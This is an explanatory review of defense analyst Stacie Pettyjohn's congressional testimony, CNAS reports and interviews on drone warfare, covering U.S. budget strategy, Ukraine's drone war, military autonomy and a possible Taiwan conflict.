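# Stacie Pettyjohn's interviews, podcasts and testimony on drones and military AI

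## Pettyjohn's background and 2021 testimony to Congress

Stacie Pettyjohn is an American defense analyst who directs the Defense Program at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Journalists and podcast hosts often interview her about drone warfare, though she came to the subject fairly late. After earning a doctorate in foreign affairs at the University of Virginia, she spent over ten years at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the U.S. military. According to the biography CNAS gave Congress in 2021, she co-directed RAND's Center for Gaming from 2014 to 2020 and ran the Strategy and Doctrine Program in Project Air Force, RAND's research division for the Air Force, from 2019 to 2021. "Gaming" here means wargaming, in which people play the leaders of each side in an imagined conflict while analysts study their decisions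 and estimate the consequences. The 2021 biography lists half a dozen areas of expertise, none of them drones, but her current CNAS biography lists the effect of drones on warfare first among her projects.

CNAS (2021) announced her appointment as director on March 30, 2021, less than four months before her testimony. In 2020, she had volunteered on the defense transition team for the Biden administration, whose budget she later criticized.

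In an older report, CNAS says it "does not take institutional positions", so each author is responsible for what he or she writes. The think tank does seek influence, however, and CNAS (2026) gives the Defense Program's aim as "concrete impact on defense policy".

### Drones, autonomy and cost exchange

A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, boat or ground vehicle, steered remotely or by its own software. Large reusable aircraft such as the American MQ-9 Reaper mostly find and watch targets, which is called intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), though the Reaper also carries missiles. First-person-view (FPV) drones are small and cheap, and a pilot watching the drone's camera feed usually steers it into the target. One-way attack drones also destroy themselves on the target, and some, like Iran's Shahed-136, fly hundreds of miles to reach it. Representative Rob Wittman (2025) cited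 the 2024 attack on Tower 22, a U.S. outpost in Jordan, where a one-way attack drone killed three service members and injured over 40.

Autonomy is a machine's ability to do a task without continuous human control, and drones gain it one task at a time. Under plain remote control, a person steers throughout, and an enemy who jams the radio link can defeat the drone. An autopilot can hold a course or fly to set coordinates. With more capable software, a person picks the target and the drone homes in on it alone. With even more capable software, the drone searches an area and chooses the target itself. Drones in a swarm must also coordinate with one another, so a hundred drones launched at once are not a swarm if each simply flies its own route.

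Cost exchange compares what an attacker spends on a weapon with what the defender spends to stop it. Suppose a $50,000 drone draws a $1 million interceptor. The defender has spent twenty times as much as the attacker, and has done so even if the interceptor hits. (The ratio leaves out the value of whatever the drone would have destroyed, which may well justify the shot. It matters most when the attacker can keep sending drones and the defender runs out of interceptors.)

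### Three strategies on one budget

On July 20, 2021, the House Armed Services Committee heard three outside witnesses on the Pentagon's $715 billion budget request for fiscal year 2022. The hearing was about spending, though drones come up in the committee's transcript, *Nongovernmental Views on the Fiscal Year 2022 Department of Defense Budget* (2023). Pettyjohn, who appeared by video, testified with Mandy Smithberger of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that wanted to spend less, and Roger Zakheim of the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation and Institute, who wanted to spend more.

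Pettyjohn argued that the Pentagon was trying to do too much with too little and could lose a war against China or Russia as a result. Her evidence came from CNAS's *Risky Business* (2021), a report she had written with Becca Wasser and Jennie Matuschak and released that same day. They drew up three defense strategies, designed a military force for each under the same flat budget, and played the forces in tabletop exercises, which are wargames that people talk through without moving troops. Govini, a data company, helped develop the strategies and run the games. The scenarios included a full invasion of Taiwan or the Baltic states and "subconventional" aggression, meaning land grabs and harassment that stop short of open war.

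One strategy, day-to-day competition, funds a large, visible force that confronts Chinese ships and aircraft every day. It keeps older weapons in service instead of investing in advanced technology. In the exercises, this force lost the big war in both East Asia and Europe. It also failed to stop or reverse the land grabs, even though it was meant to contest that sort of pressure.

Full-spectrum competition divides funding among keeping most of the existing force ready, some modernization, and guarding against many threats. The resulting force also failed against both the invasions and the land grabs. Pettyjohn told the committee that this approach came closest to what the Biden administration was doing.

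Under high-end deterrence, the Pentagon retires old weapons, shrinks the force, and puts the savings into long-range missiles, tougher bases and research on robotics, artificial intelligence and hypersonic weapons. On the same budget, that force could win one big war and also reverse a land grab.

This would mean accepting more risk in the near term, in other regions and against other threats. Pettyjohn is franker about this in her written statement, CNAS's *The Fiscal Year 2022 Defense Budget and Future Options for the Pentagon* (2021), than in her spoken one. Most of the money would come from the active-duty Army, because ground troops play a supporting role in the Pacific. The president would have to use the military less, with a smaller presence to support Afghanistan and fewer punitive strikes on Iranian targets in Iraq and Syria.

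The exercises held the budget constant while changing the force, so comparing the three strategies is informative, probably more so than any single result. But the opponents were China and Russia, so the games tested high-end deterrence in the wars that suit it best. They did not test it in places where it accepts risk, such as the Middle East, where the United States would be at war with Iran in 2026. The three strategies were also deliberately pure types, and no administration would adopt one unmixed.

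The plan relies on autonomy to let the Army shrink without weakening the military as a whole. Pettyjohn wrote that advances in autonomy and AI would "enhance the lethality of a smaller force with more unmanned systems". This is a forecast, and she offered no test of it in the statement. If the advances don't have that effect, or have it only twenty years later, the country will be left with a smaller military that lacks the added lethality.

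### Missiles first, autonomy later

The committee's chairman, Adam Smith, a Democrat from Washington State, talked the most about drones that morning. In his opening remarks, he said that large platforms no longer survived as well as they used to, and pointed to the drone swarms in recent fighting in the Middle East and in "the Armenian conflict", the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. He said that a swarm costing, as he recalled, under a million dollars had enormous punch, was hard to see coming, and could get into areas that a $75 million F-35 fighter could not.

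By those figures, one F-35 costs as much as 75 swarms. The comparison is rough because an F-35 flies far, returns and does many jobs. Smith was also comparing two attacking weapons, which is not cost exchange in the strict sense. Still, Smith was right to ask whether the Pentagon's list of required weapons had kept up with what cheap ones could do. Pettyjohn did not address that question in any of her answers.

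Smith asked Pettyjohn directly why the United States had to be able to win an all-out war with China or Russia, when far weaker countries had deterred the United States for years with far less money. Pettyjohn answered that the aim was deterrence by denial, which means preventing an attack by convincing the enemy that it would fail. Smith replied that the enemy only had to expect the war to do it too much harm. Pettyjohn agreed that the United States could rely on that strategy, which she called punishment, but said that denial was the "gold standard" and did not require infinite resources if planners limited it to specific missions.

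I think it fair to say that the two were arguing about slightly different things.

Pettyjohn said her preferred force could stop an invasion fleet, which is a much smaller task than defeating China. But in her opening statement she had talked about winning a war against a great power, so it is understandable that Smith took her to mean defeating China. Smith said that once you accept the premise of all-out war, "you may as well push the button to infinity" on defense spending. That worry also partly applies to stopping an invasion, because a China that keeps getting richer can keep making it more expensive to do so.

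Smith then asked what the Pentagon was failing to buy. Pettyjohn first named long-range munitions: missiles against ships, missiles that home in on radars, and weapons that hit armored vehicles over a wide area. She then named inexpensive protection for bases. Looking ahead, she added AI and autonomy, to keep the American edge over the long run and to reduce personnel costs. In her written statement, she described those costs as growing faster than the budget as a whole.

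She came back to munitions several times that morning. When Representative Mikie Sherrill asked about them, noting their importance to the workforce in her New Jersey district, Pettyjohn said that American forces had run out of munitions in every war game she had conducted. They also lacked the right kinds, so they had to move closer to the enemy and take more risk. When Representative Mike Gallagher asked for the one thing that would deter a war over Taiwan, she again named long-range munitions, along with more resilient bases.

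Representative Rick Larsen asked whether the budget had "an everything problem". Pettyjohn said it did not, but that it had gaps. This time she began with undersea weapons, unmanned systems "for the future" and a new generation of fighter aircraft, and put munitions last. She said the military also needed a way to do ISR where enemy defenses are strong. That might be a network of autonomous drones passing data to one another or a single aircraft able to slip through the defenses, and she did not choose between them. This was the closest she came to describing a drone she wanted, and its job was to find targets for missiles. Smith was the one who discussed cheap drones that are themselves weapons that day, a subject Pettyjohn would discuss at length in her interviews on Ukraine.

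She discussed AI further in a written reply to Representative James Langevin, who had asked about Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon effort to connect sensors to weapons across all the services, with AI helping to sort the data and speed up decisions. Pettyjohn judged the spending reasonable for that year. However, AI needs steady funding, and she could not tell whether the spending would last because the request came without the usual multiyear plan. She was more troubled that the Army, the Navy and the Air Force were each building their own version, and it was not clear how these would fit together. The Air Force had asked for $204 million for its version, about $245 million less than it had earlier planned, which she read as a sign of more careful planning rather than lost interest.

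Smithberger answered the same question with more suspicion. She wrote that every system that joins the network gives an enemy another way in, and that the force that can still fight well when its network fails will likely win. A remotely steered drone has the same weakness on a small scale, because it depends on a link to its operator.

### The trouble with buying new weapons

Pettyjohn's plan depends on the Pentagon turning research into working weapons, and nobody at the hearing thought the Pentagon was good at this. The problem is usually called the "valley of death". Zakheim told the committee that it occurs when a new technology gets research money and perhaps a pilot project, but is abandoned because it never wins a place in an established purchasing program, where the large sums are. Pettyjohn told Langevin that the Pentagon should invest more in science and technology and reform its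 buying and budgeting so that it could bring in private-sector inventions "at speed and scale".

In her written testimony in *Non-Governmental Views on the Fiscal Year 2022 Defense Budget*, Smithberger (2021) warned against moving too fast, arguing that the Pentagon too often gives up proven and usually cheaper weapons for immature ones that arrive late and over budget. Over a decade, it had cancelled programs after spending more than $46 billion on them. The programs that did arrive on time were largely derivatives of older, proven systems. Her remedy was to "fly before we buy", or finish testing a weapon before ordering it in quantity. She also linked failed programs to deaths. After several replacements for the MH-53 helicopter's minesweeping role failed, the Navy kept the old helicopters flying for years past their intended life while newer programs took priority for money, and accidents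 killed more than 130 service members.

Representative Sara Jacobs used this against Pettyjohn, listing recent failures such as the littoral combat ship and the abandoned electromagnetic railgun. She said that "divest to invest" was harder than it sounded, "because we are actually not good at that invest piece either". Pettyjohn agreed that the recent record was poor but argued that keeping old weapons also costs money. Old ships and aircraft get more expensive to run every year, they crowd out new purchases, and eventually nobody can extend their lives any further. That is a sound reason to replace old weapons at some point, but it does not show that the replacements will work. On that question, she could say only that the Pentagon had to learn to buy better.

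The only drone that members discussed by name was the MQ-9 Reaper, which came up as an old weapon worth keeping. Representative Steven Horsford of Nevada objected to the Air Force's plan to stop buying it, saying that it flew 11 percent of the service's hours for 2.6 percent of its flying costs. Smithberger replied that in too many cases the promised replacement was only a PowerPoint. Pettyjohn did not discuss the Reaper, but her call for ISR that could work against strong defenses suggests an argument against buying more, since a slow, unstealthy aircraft that is cost-effective over Afghanistan may not last long near China.

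Mike Rogers of Alabama, the committee's senior Republican, said of Pettyjohn, "I like the way she thinks," and had no questions for her. Both feared losing to China, but they disagreed about the budget. Rogers had just attacked it for being too small, for retiring weapons before their replacements were ready and for cutting the size of the Army. Pettyjohn had testified that the existing total could pay for a winning force if the Pentagon retired more weapons and cut the Army further.

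Roll Call's *Pentagon budget puts US at risk of Chinese and Russian aggression* (2021) also blurred the difference between Zakheim's and Pettyjohn's views. It opened by attributing to the witnesses Zakheim's complaint that the budget took too much near-term risk for the sake of the future, but Pettyjohn wanted the next budget to take more of that risk.

### A return to Congress in 2023

Pettyjohn appeared before Congress again at least once, in a closed-door session of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party on April 26, 2023. A week earlier, members of that committee had played the American side in a CNAS exercise about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2027. *Bad Blood* (Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick, 2023) reported that the American side used up its long-range anti-ship missiles in three days and would have used up its long-range land-attack missiles within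 ten to fourteen days. After about a week of simulated fighting, the American side had lost over 90 aircraft and China over 100 surface ships, and neither was near victory.

Pettyjohn and colleagues cautioned that they had run the exercise only once and that such games are "not intended to be predictive". They had also assumed, generously, that by 2027 the Pentagon would have made the investments in munitions and base defenses that they were recommending to Congress. The missiles still ran out, which makes the shortage more worrying. They asked for more munitions, bombers and submarines, and for bases that could absorb a first strike, but made no recommendation about drones.

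## Interviews on Ukraine's drone war, 2024 to early 2025

Less than a year after the Taiwan exercise, Pettyjohn published *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a long CNAS report on drones in Ukraine. She argued that drones had transformed the fighting there but not the character of war, and would not decide who won. She repeated the argument on March 5 in an essay for the military affairs site War on the Rocks, *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* (2024).

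### The test for a revolution

Pettyjohn used a test from Andrew Krepinevich, a strategist who had worked in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. He defined a revolution in military affairs as a shift that changes the character of a conflict by making armed forces dramatically more effective, often ten times as effective or more, and that makes older weapons and ways of organizing an army obsolete. This takes more than new technology. Armies must also work out new ways to fight with it, connect it to their other weapons and reorganize around it, and Pettyjohn noted that armies in the middle of a war seldom find time to do all this.

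Pettyjohn wrote that drones in Ukraine fell short because human pilots still steered most of them, they were only loosely networked, and they were too small to do much damage beyond the spot they hit. The two armies also copied each other so quickly that neither kept an advantage for long.

Pettyjohn thought the drones' most important job was gathering intelligence, above all finding targets for artillery. A high-flying drone spots a possible target, a cheaper one flies in to check that it is worth attacking, and a third pinpoints the target and sends its location to the gun crew. A drone then watches where the shells land and helps the crew correct its aim. Ukrainian troops using Kropyva, a targeting app, could attack as little as 30 seconds after getting the coordinates. This process made ordinary shells far more accurate, though howitzers still did the damage.

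Drones had not replaced air forces either. The Turkish-made TB2, a large armed drone that became famous in the first weeks of the war, nearly disappeared from the front once Russia began using its air defenses freely. Pettyjohn concluded that drones survive no better than crewed aircraft, but that armies can accept losing them.

Pettyjohn called the war "at best, the early stages of a revolution" and said that more autonomous, better-connected drones might one day complete it, an idea she returned to in late 2026. She also called the question academic in many ways. That seems fair, since her advice hardly depended on the answer. She thought Washington should help Ukraine build better drones and be realistic about what they could achieve.

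Her evidence was limited. On CNAS's page for the report, Pettyjohn acknowledges that she did no field research in Ukraine and relied heavily on secondary sources, including combat videos that almost always show a hit. Her survey of the fighting also ends around September 2023, when FPV drones were only beginning to arrive in large numbers.

### The interviews

Pettyjohn discussed drones on four programs in 2024. CNAS links to recordings of three: a BBC Newshour segment of March 9, *The history and evolution of drones and their use in modern warfare* (2024); an interview with the defense podcast The Merge, *Stacie Pettyjohn on drones in Ukraine* (2024), which CNAS posted on April 28; and an episode of the podcast Squaring the Circle, *The Evolution of Drones with Stacie Pettyjohn* (2024), posted on October 27. War on the Rocks interviewed her about the essay in *Drones and the Future of Warfare*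 (2024), a members-only episode of its podcast The Insider. None of the four has a transcript. The host of The Merge wrote that they had discussed adaptation on both sides and a critical technology still missing from the battlefield, but did not name the technology.

The best written source of Pettyjohn's own words among these interviews is The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A*, an edited conversation with Tom Nagorski, the national security news site's managing editor. The interview is undated, but the site's introduction to it described the full-scale war as "nearly three years" old, which places it shortly before February 24, 2025.

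### Four limits on FPV drones

When Nagorski asked what drones could not do, Pettyjohn first cited their small payload. The bombs that FPV drones carry tend to weigh under five kilograms, which limits the damage each can do. In her essay, she had noted that a standard American 155mm artillery shell contains almost 24 pounds of explosive, while an FPV drone carries three. One FPV therefore usually disables a tank instead of destroying it, and artillery or more drones then destroy it. Rob Lee, a former Marine who studies the Russian military, described an extreme case on the podcast ChinaTalk in 2025. A Ukrainian brigade told him that it had used more than 60 FPVs to stop two Russian tanks covered in improvised armor. The first tank stopped only because its gearbox exploded.

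Range was another limit. Small drones built from commercial parts reached 10, maybe 15 or 20 kilometers, Pettyjohn said, so they had made the close fight far deadlier without extending much beyond it. (She was not counting the long-range one-way attack drones that Ukraine was already sending against refineries and air bases inside Russia.)

Cheap drones' radio signals also interfere with each other, which limits how many can fly in the same area. Pettyjohn said that this ruled out a huge swarm. Better, more expensive radios would avoid the problem, as cell phones do, but Ukraine was choosing the cheaper ones.

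Finally, Pettyjohn wrote in her essay that pilots need weeks if not months of training, and she doubted that everyone could learn. A pilot has to pick out a weak point on a moving vehicle and steer a fast drone into it. Each drone usually took two people, one to navigate and handle communications and one to fly.

These limits explain why she called FPVs "more of a complement than a replacement". By her figures, it takes eight FPVs to carry the explosive in one artillery shell. For all eight to arrive together, they need eight pilots and radios that don't interfere with one another, whereas a howitzer crew can simply load another shell.

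Comparing explosives by weight makes artillery look more effective than it is, though, because most shells miss. Nolan Peterson is a field researcher for the Irregular Warfare Center, an American organization that prepares troops for irregular warfare. His *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War* (2026) cites data that a Ukrainian drone operator posted for one part of the front in February 2026. Artillery there had a "targeting efficiency" of about 0.5 to 1.5 percent, compared with about 50 to 60 percent for FPV units. If that means hits per shot, a hit takes about 67 to 200 shells but only about two drones. The shells would contain at least 1,600 pounds of explosive, compared with six pounds in the drones.

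One operator's data for one sector can't prove much, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even if the figures were quite inaccurate. Drones are better than artillery for killing a soldier or stopping a truck. Artillery is still better when a near miss is useful, such as when a unit wants to flatten a tree line or keep enemy troops under cover.

### Adaptation by the week

Pettyjohn told Nagorski that the scale of Ukraine's innovation had "surprised everyone". She credited necessity and ingenuity, along with a strong IT sector and a civil society that could support the army in ways Russia found harder to match. The system was also very decentralized. The government bought and delivered drones centrally, but many of the most expert units had their own workshops and relied on contacts in private industry for the rest.

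One unit in Ukraine told Pettyjohn that it ordered drones for a particular mission no more than a week ahead, so that builders could configure them for the current threat. Drones ordered earlier would probably need further changes or work less well. This is her best evidence of how fast the drone war was changing, though it comes from one unit. Others describe a similar pace. One of ten specialists interviewed by Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth (2026) for *Does the Evolution of Drone Warfare in Ukraine Constitute a Revolution* said that Russia usually had an electronic countermeasure to a new Ukrainian FPV within a month or two.

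A week's notice is hard to reconcile with the call in Pettyjohn's essay for Ukraine to move from small workshops to industrial-scale production, which meant choosing the best designs and dropping the rest. If a factory makes a million identical drones, the enemy may learn to jam all of them. The likely solution is to mass-produce a basic airframe and fit the radio, software and munition at the last moment. Peterson describes Ukrainian developers doing roughly this, with modular drones and technicians who travel to the front to upgrade them.

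Fiber-optic control is the clearest example of adapting drones to overcome a countermeasure. The drone unreels a thin glass fiber as it flies, which carries the pilot's commands and the camera's pictures, so the enemy has no radio link to jam. Pettyjohn told Nagorski it was a simple answer to the many commercial jammers at the front, though again only at tactical ranges. According to Hoffman and colleagues, Russia introduced the method in early 2024.

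Pettyjohn also said that Ukraine had stopped shooting down some Russian surveillance drones because Russia could replace them so easily that they were not worth even a Stinger, a shoulder-fired missile. Their low cost protected them, although they were no harder to hit than before.

### Drone boats

Pettyjohn told Nagorski that Ukraine "sort of did" invent drone boats from scratch. The United States and others had worked on uncrewed vessels, and she thought Iranian proxies had experimented with them, but Ukraine took the idea much further. It started with Sea-Doo jet skis and added remote controls, a camera and explosives. Later boats were more sophisticated but still small and simple. She said that denying Russia the use of the Black Sea was probably one of the biggest successes for drones in the war.

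Russia adapted by sending aircraft and helicopters to find and intercept the boats, which worked fairly well because Russia had some control of the air. Ukraine then mounted two air-to-air missiles on a new version of the boat and shot down at least one helicopter, probably more, by Pettyjohn's account. It was also building boats to carry FPV drones. By November 2025, *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025), from the Kyiv School of Economics' KSE Institute, listed naval drones with air-to-air missiles for use against fighter jets.

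The boats fit her "complement" argument less well than FPVs do. Ukraine had almost no navy for them to complement, yet Peterson credits them with helping to break the blockade of Ukraine's ports and forcing most of Russia's fleet to retreat from Crimea. Like other remotely steered drones, the boats depend on a communications link. Pettyjohn's report describes a planned attack on the port of Sevastopol that failed when operators lost control of their boats, because Elon Musk had reportedly restricted the Starlink satellite service around Crimea.

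### The four limits in 2026

Drones' range has changed the most. In an interview quoted by Peterson, Lieutenant Colonel Yevhen Bespalov, who commands Ukraine's 38th Marine Brigade, said Russian drones threatened everything up to 20 or 25 kilometers behind the front line. Infantry had to walk 25 kilometers to their positions, which took three days and sometimes a week. That reach is only slightly beyond Pettyjohn's upper figure, but newer drones fly much farther. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Unveils New FPV Drone Using Starlink for Satellite-Controlled Operations* describes a heavy FPV, the Ptashka-17 Starlink, with a range of 70 kilometers.

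Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, reported that a Chinese manufacturer was offering 100-kilometer reels on the Russian market. Their sale doesn't show that drones can strike at that distance, because a drone has to carry the fiber, and the weight reduces its range and payload. One specialist whom Hoffman and colleagues interviewed had heard of flights of up to 30 kilometers but said that most drones used spools of 15 to 20 kilometers.

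Payloads have hardly changed. The Ptashka-17 carries a 1.5-kilogram warhead. *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a smaller model, the F5, which carries one kilogram and flies six kilometers on a fiber-optic cable. Its manufacturer markets it as a mortar for assault squads, though, so companies are now selling some of the smallest drones to do artillery's job.

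Drone units can increasingly choose to avoid the radio problem, as Pettyjohn suggested they could. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that fiber-optic drones made up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. Steering by fiber avoids jamming and doesn't cause interference for other pilots. Russia has also been using fiber on its Molniya attack drones, as NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reported in November.

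Radios are also improving. Lee said in 2025 that few companies made radios strong enough for a mesh network, in which each drone relays signals for the others, and that these radios were too expensive for most uses. Moroziuk (2026) reported in *'Very difficult to defeat'* that Russia was using mesh networks in its long-range drones to make precision strikes on Kyiv, far beyond the tactical ranges that Pettyjohn had described for small drones.

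Skilled pilots remain scarce. Peterson, writing in May 2026, compared the touch needed to fly an FPV drone to playing the piano, and described units that excuse their best pilots from all other duties. Software that steers the last part of the flight could ease this shortage.

### The case for a revolution

*The Unmanned Systems Fight in Ukraine*, written by a military adviser for the site NCUO, was the bluntest reply to Pettyjohn. The adviser named her report, noted that it had circulated widely in the U.S. Air Force, and called drones a revolution, based on two years of training and advising Ukraine's forces. Pettyjohn had no comparable experience when she wrote the report, but someone who works with those forces every day sees a lot of the part of the war that drones have changed most, and may overestimate their overall effect as a result.

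Other writers use the word "revolution" more narrowly, or avoid it. Tsiporah Fried of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, calls the change a "tactical warfare revolution" in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*. Pettyjohn similarly told Nagorski that small drones had "profoundly transformed close combat". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Greg Grant have visited Ukraine regularly since September 2022, and in *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* (2025) they wrote of "the beginning of a new kind of warfare".

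Hoffman and colleagues disagree with Pettyjohn more directly, because they also start from Krepinevich. They take four components from his work: new technology, its integration into military systems, new ways of operating, and changes in organization. They find all four in Ukraine and conclude that drones amount to a military revolution, a rarer kind of change that reshapes societies as well as armies. But Pettyjohn also required an enormous gain in effectiveness, which is harder to show, because an army can make these changes and still fight only somewhat better.

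The evidence on how armies organize for drones has shifted toward Pettyjohn's critics. In March 2024, President Zelensky had only just announced a separate drone service, which Pettyjohn said could be "the harbinger of a revolution" but might also make it harder to combine drones with other weapons. Oleksandra Molloy, writing for the Australian Army Research Centre, calls Ukraine's reorganization "without precedent". The army went from no formal specialty for drone operators to several, plus a separate branch for unmanned systems. Russia has created its own branch and, according to Ukraine's commander in chief, planned to have 165,000 people in it by the end of 2026.

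The casualty figures are the best evidence against Pettyjohn's judgment that surveillance and targeting mattered more than drone strikes. In the summer of 2025, Lee asked more than 15 Ukrainian commanders and intelligence officers what share of casualties drones caused, and the most common answer was 80 percent. One brigade commander estimated that artillery had caused 90 percent in the summer of 2023. NCUO's *Ukraine Lessons for SOF in Large Scale Combat Operations* says drones overtook artillery in early 2024, at about the time Pettyjohn's report came out. Her judgment therefore seems to have been right for 2023.

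The figures for 2026 are higher still. Ukraine's military command claimed 35,351 Russian casualties in March and attributed 96 percent of them to drones, Peterson writes. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) reports the Defense Ministry's total through late October. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defense minister, said in September that drones accounted for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). These claims all come from the Ukrainian side, and the first two probably rest on the same count, since both give about 34,000 drone casualties for March. *Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment podcast, used a lower figure of about 70 percent for the war, which still makes drones the main killer.

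Lee doubts that the share would carry over to another war. Russia often sends soldiers forward one or two at a time, and shells are an inefficient way to kill one person. When North Korean troops attacked in larger groups in Russia's Kursk region, Ukrainian artillery inflicted heavy casualties on them as soon as it could fire freely. Lee expects artillery to cause the most deaths in a large conventional war, at least at first. This supports Pettyjohn's view that drones and artillery complement each other better than it rebuts the claim that drones have revolutionized warfare, because drones are a large part of the reason Russia no longer attacks in large groups. Pettyjohn herself had written that drones made it hard to mass troops.

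Pettyjohn also argues that drones have given neither side a decisive edge. Layton Mandle agrees in War Room, the online journal of the U.S. Army War College, noting that Russia acquired its own drone arsenal, which reduced Ukraine's head start. Feldstein's description of Russia gaining very few square miles over a year supports their view. But a stalemate doesn't show that war has stayed the same. Hoffman and colleagues cite historians who count nuclear weapons among the five military revolutions since the 17th century, even though both superpowers had them.

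## Autonomy, Taiwan and defense against drones, mid-2024 to 2025

In early 2024, Pettyjohn wrote that more autonomous drones might one day complete a revolution in warfare. She gave her fullest account of what those drones would do in *Countering the Swarm*, an episode of the University of South Florida podcast At the Boundary that CNAS posted on September 22, 2025. The other guest was Molly Campbell, a CNAS research assistant and her co-author on two drone reports.

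The most immediate use Pettyjohn described for software was guiding an attack drone through the last part of its flight, where jamming can cut the pilot's link. This is called "terminal guidance", and it is an alternative to fiber-optic control, which also gets around jamming. In Ukraine, she had seen several companies developing a module that fits over a drone's camera. The pilot clicks on a pixel, and if the link then fails, the drone keeps flying toward that spot. Pettyjohn called this "not at all sophisticated". A person still chooses the target, and the software doesn't need to identify it.

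Pettyjohn also wants to automate more of the defense against drones. Patriot, an Army air defense system, and Aegis, the Navy's, can already engage targets autonomously because the decision has to be made so quickly. Defenders have between 30 seconds and a couple of minutes to find a drone and shoot it down, and probably less when many arrive together. She wants AI to confirm that an object is a hostile drone and speed up the response.

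Coordination is harder. Pettyjohn said that in a real swarm "the collective optimizes its behavior to achieve its mission". Russia has launched raids of 500 or even 800 drones on Ukraine, but those drones did not coordinate in this way. She expected real swarms "before we know it", but gave no date.

Pettyjohn explained what was pushing autonomy forward better than what was holding it back. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment is more useful on the obstacles. Both appeared in a June 2025 Hoover Institution podcast episode, *Autonomy Now, Ukraine, Iran, China, and the Drone Revolution*, but Pettyjohn spoke only about China's drones. Kofman called autonomy in Ukraine "still fairly nascent" and said that people piloted nearly everything. An FPV team might need three people and a driver, plus a second crew for the night shift, so an army short of soldiers has a reason to want autonomy even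 where there is no jamming.

Several of her other interviews are available in writing only as short summaries. On The Merge in April 2024, she discussed a missing technology that may be autonomy, but CNAS's summary doesn't identify it. That November, Pettyjohn and Kosloff (2024) discussed AI's role in future wars for War on the Rocks in *Drones, AI, and the Changing Nature of Warfare*. She also appeared on two BBC programs in 2025, one in August about drones' effect on warfare (CNAS, *How Are Drones Changing the Landscape of Modern Warfare?*, 2025) and one in November about the companies that make them (CNAS, *Drones*, 2025).

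### Human control

Pettyjohn says little about human control over the use of force. On At the Boundary, she volunteered that "we have serious concerns" about a weapon that finds, chooses and attacks a target "without any human oversight", then moved on to more limited kinds of autonomy already in use. She did not say what the concerns were, or whether a person should approve each target or only the area a drone may search. She said almost nothing about AI safety, meaning how the software might fail and how an army would find out in time.

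This matters for her own proposal to have AI identify threats. During the Navy's long fight against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea, the United States lost three fighter aircraft, one of them to fire from an American ship. Pettyjohn thought the strain of being constantly on alert had contributed to these accidents. Software doesn't get tired, which supports her proposal. But software that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a drone may make the same mistake on every ship that uses it, and a crew with seconds to decide will find it hard to overrule the software. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, discussed a related danger, which the host summed up as "generals over-trusting their dashboards", on ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* in 2026.

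Retired general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan expect autonomy sooner and want armies to prepare for it now. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) predicts that autonomous systems will "very soon" stop operating individually and will in time form units as large as battalions. It warns that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." According to Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype*, they also think redesigning command will matter more than having the most drones. Pettyjohn uses Krepinevich's test for a revolution, which puts similar weight on reorganization.

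Paul Scharre, CNAS's executive vice president, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, is more worried by the same prospect. He told Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast that combat could reach a tipping point where it becomes too fast for people to take part in the decisions. He asked, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" and said that nobody had a good answer.

Pettyjohn accepts much of Petraeus and Flanagan's premise. She said that more sophisticated autonomy was coming "whether we want it or not", because jamming makes it necessary. But jamming only explains why a drone should be able to finish an attack that a person has started, not why it should choose the target. The need for speed does explain that, but her best examples of that need, Patriot and Aegis, are defensive systems that shoot at things flying toward them. An attack drone searching a town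 can make more kinds of mistakes than those systems can, and it usually has more time to ask a person.

Events since then have mostly gone the way she expected, though perhaps faster. The Cipher Brief relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Ukrainian troops had used AI-powered swarms of three to eight drones, running software from the company Swarmer, more than 100 times. A hundred such missions would involve 300 to 800 drones, about as many as Russia sends in one large raid. In January 2026, Bateman and Feldstein were still asking why nobody had seen full autonomy. By March, Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, were discussing fully autonomous American weapons that were being tested. On June 12, Small Wars Journal ran the headline "Line Crossed? Fully Autonomous Drones Kill Russian Soldiers". If the headline is accurate, the kind of weapon that gave Pettyjohn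 "serious concerns" was killing people less than nine months after she voiced them, though one such attack doesn't mean these weapons are common.

### Why Taiwan is not Ukraine

In June 2024, Pettyjohn, Campbell and Hannah Dennis published *Swarms over the Strait*, a CNAS report on how drones might affect a war over Taiwan. They studied the recent wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, compiled almost 30 years of data on military drone sales and transfers, and ran a tabletop exercise to work out how each side might use drones. They concluded that if China invaded Taiwan at that time, it would be better placed to use drones than the United States or Taiwan.

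China already had a large, varied fleet of fairly cheap drones, while American and Taiwanese forces had neither the numbers nor the right mix to defeat an invasion. Distance added to the American disadvantage. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, and China can launch from its own coast, while the American base on Guam is more than 2,500 kilometers from Taiwan. American drones therefore need long range and enough endurance to stay useful once they arrive, which makes them more expensive. FPV pilots in Ukraine sit within about 20 kilometers of their targets, and the cheap drones common at the front there would mostly be useless to American forces unless someone got them to Taiwan first.

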